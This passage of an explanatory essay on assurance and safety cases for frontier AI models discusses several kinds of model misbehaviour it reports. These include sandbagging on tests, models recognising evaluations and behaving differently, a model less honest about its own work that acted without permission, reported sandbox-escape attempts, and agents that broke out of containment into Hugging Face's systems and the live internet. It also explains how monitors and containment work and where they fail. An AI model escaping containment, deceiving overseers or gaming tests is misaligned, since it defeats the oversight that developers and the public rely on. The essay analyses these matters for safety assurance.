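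The framework does not specify who that person is. It leaves roles, and limits for performance and risk, to each system's assurance plan. It can therefore be used for a logistics program as well as for an armed vehicle, but it also means that developers write the rules by which others will judge their work. In the Nimrod's case, the project team graded the fatal hazard as tolerable. A good plan for the mine-hunter would give that decision to someone outside the programme, and would require the commander whose ships follow the map to know what risk they are accepting.

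### Test capacity and the cost of delay

Many people in American defence believe that testing takes too long. Michèle Flournoy, Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz wrote in 2020 (quoted by Tate) that testing must not become "a barrier to fielding AI-enabled systems" in time to be useful, but they also insisted that the systems must deserve trust. Kapusta and colleagues blame part of the delay on developers having to repeat tests and write slightly different reports for several offices. They expect a single assurance case with clear requirements to save time, though they report no trial in which it did.

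Delay also carries risks. While the navy tests the mine-hunter, sailors may keep searching for mines from crewed ships. The software may also be out of date when it enters service, especially if opponents change their mines. The Department of Defense says that slow guidance must not cause the United States to lose its parity with, or dominance over, its adversaries.

The department is also clear that new technology must not arrive faster than testers can evaluate it. If testers have too little time, the risk passes to the people who use the system. Faults found late also cause delays, often longer ones, because the developers may have to redesign a finished vehicle.

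A shortage of test capacity makes both problems worse. The department describes its test facilities as outdated and designed for older kinds of system. Ranges lack automated tools, computing power and data storage for autonomous systems, and realistic simulations are at an early stage or do not exist. Most of the few suitable facilities were built for a single programme, so the next programme may have to build its own. The National Academies had already reported a lack of test capacity in 2023. The department is investing in shared digital test ranges, which could shorten the wait for testing without lowering the standard of evidence.

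In 2025 the Pentagon reduced its central oversight of testing by shrinking the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which issued Manual 5000.101. Each programme may now have fewer reviews to wait for. The armed services can run the trials themselves. The case against the cut is that they often want the systems they are testing, and a smaller central office has less time to check whether a trial was realistic or a report left out bad results.

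Whether more testing is worth the delay depends on what the tests are likely to find. Suppose that six more months of trials would mean one additional injury among sailors who search for mines by older methods. If the trials have a 20% chance of revealing a fault that would otherwise injure ten people, they prevent two injuries on average and are worth the delay. At a 5% chance, they prevent only half an injury on average, which is less than the harm the delay causes. People who want to field the vehicle sooner therefore need evidence that it is better than the present method, and people who want more tests should explain which faults they could still reveal.

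## A general-purpose AI model with no fixed use

The mine-hunting vehicle has one task, so its developers can work out what might go wrong with it. A general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot or coding assistant, has no particular task. One customer uses it to summarise contracts, while another connects it to tools for running programs and sending messages, and lets it maintain a company's software. Developers call a model that acts through such tools an agent, and they call the most capable current models frontier models.

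Engineers usually find hazards by starting from what a system is for and asking how each part could fail. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, explain that this method fails for a language model because the model learns to predict text, and its developers find out afterwards what else it can do. For example, it may turn out to be good at finding weaknesses in software even though nobody made that a requirement.

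A general-purpose model also has no operational design domain, because users keep inventing new uses. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments can receive 10^500 different requests that are 100 fragments long, and a small change of wording can change the answer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early proposal, expected the model's developers to justify its safety and left out the companies that build products on it. The developer therefore has to argue about uses that other people will choose. The product companies have a different problem. Lee and colleagues point out that the supplier can change the model without notice, so the system a company assessed may no longer be the one it is running.

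### The cyber template of 2024

An inability argument doesn't require a specific domain. If a model lacks the ability to cause a certain harm, it cannot cause that harm in any use, so nobody has to list the uses. In 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic called this probably the cleanest argument that the models of the time would not cause a catastrophe.

In the same year, Arthur Goemans and colleagues worked out such an argument for cyberattacks in a template for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The template uses the claims-arguments-evidence form. Lee and colleagues consider it a change of method because the case centres on test results about the model's abilities, whereas an older case would have centred on an analysis of the design.

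The template has four layers under its top claim. Developers first write risk models, each describing who could use the AI to harm whom, and how. They then derive proxy tasks from each risk model, which are harmless stand-ins for steps in the attack. Next, they set the test conditions, such as which tools the model gets, and finally report the results. The outline below follows this structure, but its tasks and figures are invented.

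```
C1  Releasing the model does not create an unacceptable cyber risk
    C2  The risk models cover every serious way it could add to the risk
    C3  Risk model A: it does not enable a beginner to break into
        a company's network
        C4  A model that could do this could also solve proxy tasks 1-20
        C5  The model cannot solve them, even with good tools and
            expert help
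            E1  Automated tests: 20 tasks, 3 attempts each, none solved
            E2  Trial: beginners with the model do no better than
                beginners with a search engine
    C6  Risk model B: it does not make an expert's attacks much faster
        (same structure)
```

The argument depends mostly on C4. The proxy tasks must be easier than the real attack, so that a model that fails them could not carry out the attack. If a proxy task requires something the real attack does not, such as answering in an unusual format, the model may fail the task and still be dangerous.

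### From "failed our tests" to "cannot"

Sixty failed attempts show only that the model's success rate is probably low, not that it cannot solve the tasks. The formula that gave the test distances for driverless cars puts the rate below about 5%, at 95% confidence. At a 5% rate, an attacker who made 60 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success, and could easily make more. To claim that 1,000 attempts would have at most a 5% chance of producing a success, the developer would need about 58,000 failures in a row. The evidence from the 60 attempts is weaker still because three attempts at the same task are not independent.

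The testers may also have missed capabilities that someone with better tools, more computing time or a better way to divide up the work could draw out. After the model's release, users can train it further, and they discover new techniques. C5 therefore becomes less certain over time even if the model stays the same, so the case needs an expiry date, as the stop-sign recogniser's does.

Finally, the model may have failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A warehouse robot has no comparable way to distort a braking test. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed sandbagging among the risks for which the company still had to develop tests.

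These doubts concern models that fail the tests, but the strongest models pass them, which is a more basic problem for the argument. OpenAI's framework defines two levels of dangerous ability. A model with High capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and one with Critical capability could create unprecedented ones. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI concluded on 7 August 2026 that its new model GPT-6 Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI confirmed the designation at the beginning of September.

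C5 cannot support C1 for such a model. An inability argument fails if the developer cannot rule out the ability, so OpenAI did not need proof that Astra could do unprecedented harm. The argument may still work for smaller models or for other harms.

The designation also affects when the developer needs a case. Under the 2025 framework, a High model must have sufficient safeguards before OpenAI releases it, and a Critical model must also have them during development because it could do harm before release.

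Anthropic's researchers had expected to need other arguments once they could no longer rule out the capability, and they sketched three. One would use evidence from inside the network, another would rely on safeguards that hold even if the model tries to cause harm, and the third would analyse whether training gave the model any incentive to try. All three are harder to support than an argument that the model lacks the capability.

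### Models that recognise a test

If the model could cause harm, the developer has to argue either that it will not or that something will stop it. The obvious evidence for the first claim is good behavior in a long series of tests, but a model may detect that it is being tested. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he left in 2026, warned that the latest models might aim for a good test score and behave completely differently in use, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*.

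Recognition of this kind, or evaluation awareness, is a defeater for nearly all evidence from behaviour tests. Its effect is easy to calculate in the worst case, in which the model always behaves well when it recognises a test:

```
a = share of test runs in which the model recognises the test
r = rate of misbehaviour in real use

rate in the test = (1 - a) × r

300 test runs without misbehaviour:
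a = 0:     r is below 1%  (95% confidence)
a = 0.9:   only 30 runs are informative, so r is below about 10%
```

A developer who knew *a* could correct for it. But models often don't write down that they have noticed a test, so counting the runs in which they mention it gives only a lower limit. Removing the ability to notice tests is also difficult. OpenAI's *Safety Systems*, an overview of the company's safety research, summarises a study in which reasoning about how a task will be monitored or rewarded appeared to draw on several overlapping processes.

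A model's ability to recognise tests does not weaken the evidence if the model behaves the same way in use, so the developer needs to compare its behaviour in both. OpenAI made such a comparison by accident when its staff used a model built for long tasks. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), the model failed in new ways that earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited access. The earlier tests may have missed the failures because nobody had thought of such long tasks, not because the model recognised the tests. Either way, good results in those tests would not have supported an assurance case's claim about use.

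Bad test results are more reliable evidence than good ones. A model trying to pass a test would not fail on purpose, so misbehaviour probably reflects a real tendency. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, on evidence of this kind. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the new model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and that it pushed ahead without asking for permission. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the interview in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The new model would have been released about a month after GPT-6 Astra, so even a recent assurance case for one version provides little evidence about the next.

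### Claude Opus 5.5 and the attempts to escape

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 with a system card, a developer's report on its tests of a new model. A system card is the closest thing to an assurance case that most outsiders see. It supplies evidence, but readers have to work out which claims the evidence supports.

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports Anthropic's disclosure that the model tried to escape from its sandbox in 1.5% of test runs. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions away from real systems. The news report is a thin source, and the meaning of the percentage depends heavily on the number and design of the tests. Three attempts in 200 runs would be compatible with a true rate of 0.3% to 4.3%, and 150 attempts in 10,000 runs with a true rate of about 1.3% to 1.8%.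 If the testers designed the runs to tempt the model, the rate in ordinary work could be far lower. If the model recognised 90% of the runs as tests and behaved well in those, the rate in ordinary work could be 15%.

On any of these readings, the claim "Opus 5.5 does not try to leave its sandbox" is false. The claim "It rarely tries, and the safeguards stop it when it does" could still be true, but the argument for it has to rest mostly on the safeguards. If a developer carries out 10,000 runs a day and the model attempts to escape in 1.5% of them, it makes 150 attempts a day. Safeguards that stopped 99.9% of these would still let through about one a week. To limit escapes to one in ten years, the safeguards could fail only once in about 550,000 attempts, and confirming this by testing would take more than 1.6 million attempts without a failure.

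### What OpenAI wants on paper before training continues

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI set out initial guidelines for the reinforcement learning stage of training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI believes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such training run for a frontier model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover use of the finished model by OpenAI's staff or customers.

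The documentation has to cover three technical safeguards. The details in the table come from the Indian Express and from Bu's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, written for the Chinese financial news service Wallstreetcn. The last column adds a doubt that a reviewer might raise.

| Safeguard | What the developer should document | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Agents and people have checked the training tasks for loopholes; grading penalises cheating; the share of runs in which the model recognises a test stays below a blocking threshold | The model recognises tests without mentioning it |
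| Containment | Attack exercises have tested the sandbox and everything the model can reach from it; the records of what agents did cannot be altered | The attackers in the exercise were less capable than the next version of the model |
| Monitoring | The monitor catches nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour; training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time | The misbehaviour is of an unknown kind |

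OpenAI also wants to keep automatic graders from seeing the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they act. If training rewarded reasoning that looks good, the model might learn to leave out its real plans, and monitors would lose one of their best sources of information.

The rules on who decides whether a run goes ahead resemble recommendations from the Nimrod Review more than anything in computer science. According to Bu, a second person looks for holes in the safety case, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent report, which the training team must answer. The case then goes to a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The leader of the run is accountable for the case, including in performance reviews. The company must also have a plan to pause every affected run immediately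 if somebody later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability. OpenAI wants developers to investigate the cause of any serious incident by experiment and publish the findings.

The dissent report comes close to the counter-case that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, provided the dissenter has time and nothing to lose.

OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. It attributes this to the unforeseeable complexity that each new level of capability brings. An engineer can calculate most of what will change in a slightly larger reactor, but a developer cannot do the same for a more capable model, so the guidelines contain procedures and no numerical limit for the risk of a run.

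Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks full implementation would be a large improvement. But he doubts it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, partly because he distrusts arguments that rely on listing the risks. He also wants every attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident, even if a safeguard prevents it. This rule is stricter and more useful, because prevented attempts are equivalent to near misses in other fields.

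### Evidence that containment can fail

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, agents left their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, another OpenAI model reached the live internet during training. In both cases, a claim that the environment was closed turned out to be false. Before the September incident, OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its defences. During that time, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it intended to release next and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence.

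Hundreds of agents worked together in July. *Safety Cases* (2024), which sets out an early method for advanced AI, had warned against assessing agents only one at a time. It recommends that developers first assess each small unit, such as an agent and the classifier that monitors it, and then look for harm that arises when the units interact.

After these failures, the developer's case needs a claim that somebody will notice an escape and stop it in time. In OpenAI's monitoring, as described by Help Net Security, small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. The system is supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes. The responsible team must then pause the activity unless it establishes within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring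 adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

OpenAI tested the system by replaying the July incident. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they entered Hugging Face's systems. In the September incident, the system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

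An hour for the alert and the decision would have been plenty in July. But the replay is a single case that the developers already knew, and a faster attack would leave less time. Supporting a claim that the monitor fails less than once in 100 cases takes about 300 cases without a failure, as with the mine-hunter's emergency stop. Testers would have to stage nearly all of these cases, and they can stage only the kinds of incident they have thought of.

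OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, concludes that sandboxing alone is not enough for highly capable models. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to customers, much as Waymo releases software in stages. It relies mainly on containment and monitoring during training, when it knows least about the model's behaviour, and more on alignment as the model gains access to real systems. It also says it has introduced safety cases, which it still described as a goal in September.

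Several layers are better than one, but a dishonest model could weaken the evidence for all of them at once. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment. If those models deliberately hold back, the containment will look stronger than it is. The monitors depend partly on the model writing down what it intends, which a dishonest model might not do.

### Three proposals for the structure

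OpenAI's guidelines specify what a case should contain but not how to structure its claims. Three proposals from safety researchers do describe a structure. To compare them, suppose a hospital wants a general-purpose model to read patients' emails and move their appointments.

Ibrahim Habli and colleagues at York proposed the **BIG argument** (balanced, integrated and grounded) in 2025. A balanced case covers safety together with concerns such as privacy and fairness, so the hospital would have to examine whether patients with poor English lose appointments more often. An integrated case links the social, ethical and technical arguments, so a reviewer can trace the fairness claim down to a software requirement. A grounded case follows established safety practice by matching the effort to the risk and assessing the system in its context. York's earlier methods, SACE and AMLAS, fit into this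 structure. The dangerous abilities of a frontier model get their own part of the argument, which has the fewest established methods to support it.

The **reusable templates** that Lee and colleagues published in January 2026 start from the single steps of the argument. They sort claims, arguments and evidence into types and combine them into four patterns for problems that recur with AI:

- discovering abilities and failures through testing
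- comparing the AI with what it replaces when nobody knows the right answer
- keeping the case valid when the model changes
- deciding whether a risk is below an agreed threshold

Their own example is a system that helps a government evaluate tenders. No outside standard exists for a tender's "correct" score, so the case has to compare the AI with human evaluators. The hospital could similarly argue that the model makes no more mistakes than its present staff. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such arguments are weaker because nobody certified the people or systems used as the baseline. Using a template also makes a case quicker to write but doesn't make its claims more likely to be true.

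Conventional assurance requires a thorough understanding of every critical component, which **Bloomfield and Rushby** (2024) consider infeasible for machine learning. They therefore want safety to depend on several layers of simpler guards, like the monitor and fallback in the hybrid ACAS Xu, and as little as possible on the AI. At the hospital, a short program could let the model move an appointment only to a free slot within two weeks, prevent it from cancelling any, and limit it to 50 changes an hour. The hospital could then show that the worst outcome is a limited number of wrong dates, without having to show that the model understands the emails.

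The guard would not recognise an email in which a patient describes a heart attack. That takes a component that can interpret language, which would probably be another AI model with similar blind spots. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many guards will need AI to perceive what is going on, and recommend using different kinds of component and keeping each one's conditions very narrow.

| | What the hospital's case mainly argues | What it has to know about the model | Where it is weakest |
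|---|---|---|---|
| BIG argument | The whole service is acceptable for its patients | How its abilities could cause harm in this service | The part about the model itself |
| Reusable templates | Each claim has a suitable kind of argument and evidence | How it compares with a baseline, and what changes with each update | The choice of baseline |
| Bloomfield and Rushby | Guards limit the harm whatever the model does | Very little, if a simple guard can do the job | Harm that only another AI could recognise |

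The hospital could combine the proposals, using the BIG argument for the overall structure, a guard for the appointments and a template for the comparison with staff. The guard probably adds the most safety for the least evidence, so it makes sense to start there and use the other methods for whatever the guard cannot catch.

All of this works because the hospital has given the model a specific use and therefore an operational design domain. The developer that trains the model cannot give it either. OpenAI's containment is a guard in Bloomfield and Rushby's sense, but the monitoring it relies on is done largely by AI.

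### Where the system ends

Austin Long, a doctoral safety researcher at York, doubts that the engineers' methods work at all for highly capable AI. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) begins with the first step of any safety assessment, drawing a boundary around the system. If engineers draw it too tightly, they overlook risks they are responsible for, and if they draw it too widely, they have to answer for things they cannot control. Their next step is to state the operating domain.

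Long argues that, for a highly capable AI, both steps run into unsolved scientific problems in agent foundations, a theoretical field that studies what an agent is and how it relates to its surroundings.

Suppose an agent that maintains a company's software writes a small program and leaves it running, saves notes for its own later use, and asks another company's agent for help. It is hard to say whether the program, the notes and the second agent are part of the system. Unlike a collision-avoidance network, whose boundary stays where engineers drew it, this agent extends its own boundary. It also changes the conditions it works in, so its operating domain is not fixed either. In July 2026, the agents reached Hugging Face's servers, which nobody had included in the description of the test environment.

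Engineers had argued the opposite before Long wrote. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, published in March, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) find serious limitations in the safety cases that AI alignment researchers have sketched, and want the researchers to learn from industries with long experience of the method. Their definition of a safety case also includes the context, so a safety case that omits the context would be incomplete.

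On that basis, an engineer could answer Long that a boundary is a decision about responsibility and does not have to express a deep truth about agency. The company can declare that everything its agent creates is part of the system, log it and delete it after each job. It can also enforce an operating domain instead of describing one, as OpenAI does by training without live internet access. Engineers have long drawn useful boundaries around organisations of people without a complete theory of human behaviour.

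This answer is convincing as long as the enforcement holds. If a model runs in an isolated cluster, the engineers can test the barrier and state the domain precisely. Long's objection is strongest for an agent that millions of people use on the open internet, where no such barrier exists. The more capable that agent is, the less its developer can assume that it will stay within written limits.

### Who can check the developer's case

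The developer knows the model best and has the strongest interest in releasing it. Under OpenAI's guidelines, three kinds of official can veto a training run, and all of them work for OpenAI. The guidelines also say that internal oversight bodies should see the safety case and that auditors should have enough access to verify it. Lee and colleagues go further, proposing that government bodies or accredited outsiders check each case before approval and that approved versions be kept in a register so that others can trace changes.

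American agencies have so far only made recommendations. On 16 October 2026, the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents exceed their limits. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies recommend that developers work with independent auditors to assess their controls and monitoring, and start or resume training only if their own senior leadership is satisfied with the risk.

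The most detailed outside review so far comes from agreements that OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes them:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
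| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, with access to safety-case documents | Six weeks; no public results on internal models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo has a team of six for four months, and its assessment is structured as four claims like those in an assurance case: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The fourth claim supports the third, because an absence of observed attempts is weak evidence if attempts could go unnoticed. If OpenAI declines to confirm something its staff told the assessors, Apollo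 may say so publicly, which is a useful protection against silent omissions.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, matching a promise by Anthropic. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but considers the pledge unfulfilled because the engagements are short, the assessors cannot read the company's internal messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. Mikita Balesni, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, recalls auditors negotiating over small improvements in access after Altman's pledge. None of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

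A shared yardstick would help outsiders too. Around the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the first threshold would concentrate on whether people can still monitor the model. The proposal would measure capability partly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text:

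```
perplexity = 1 / (geometric mean of the probabilities that the model
             gave to the words that actually came next)

Probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8:
geometric mean = (1/64)^(1/3) = 1/4, so perplexity = 4
```

A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A lower value is better. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that values from different laboratories are hard to compare and that the measure does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in what they can do as agents. OpenAI published its models' values, but it calculated them on internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal leaves open who would enforce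 the thresholds and what part governments would play.
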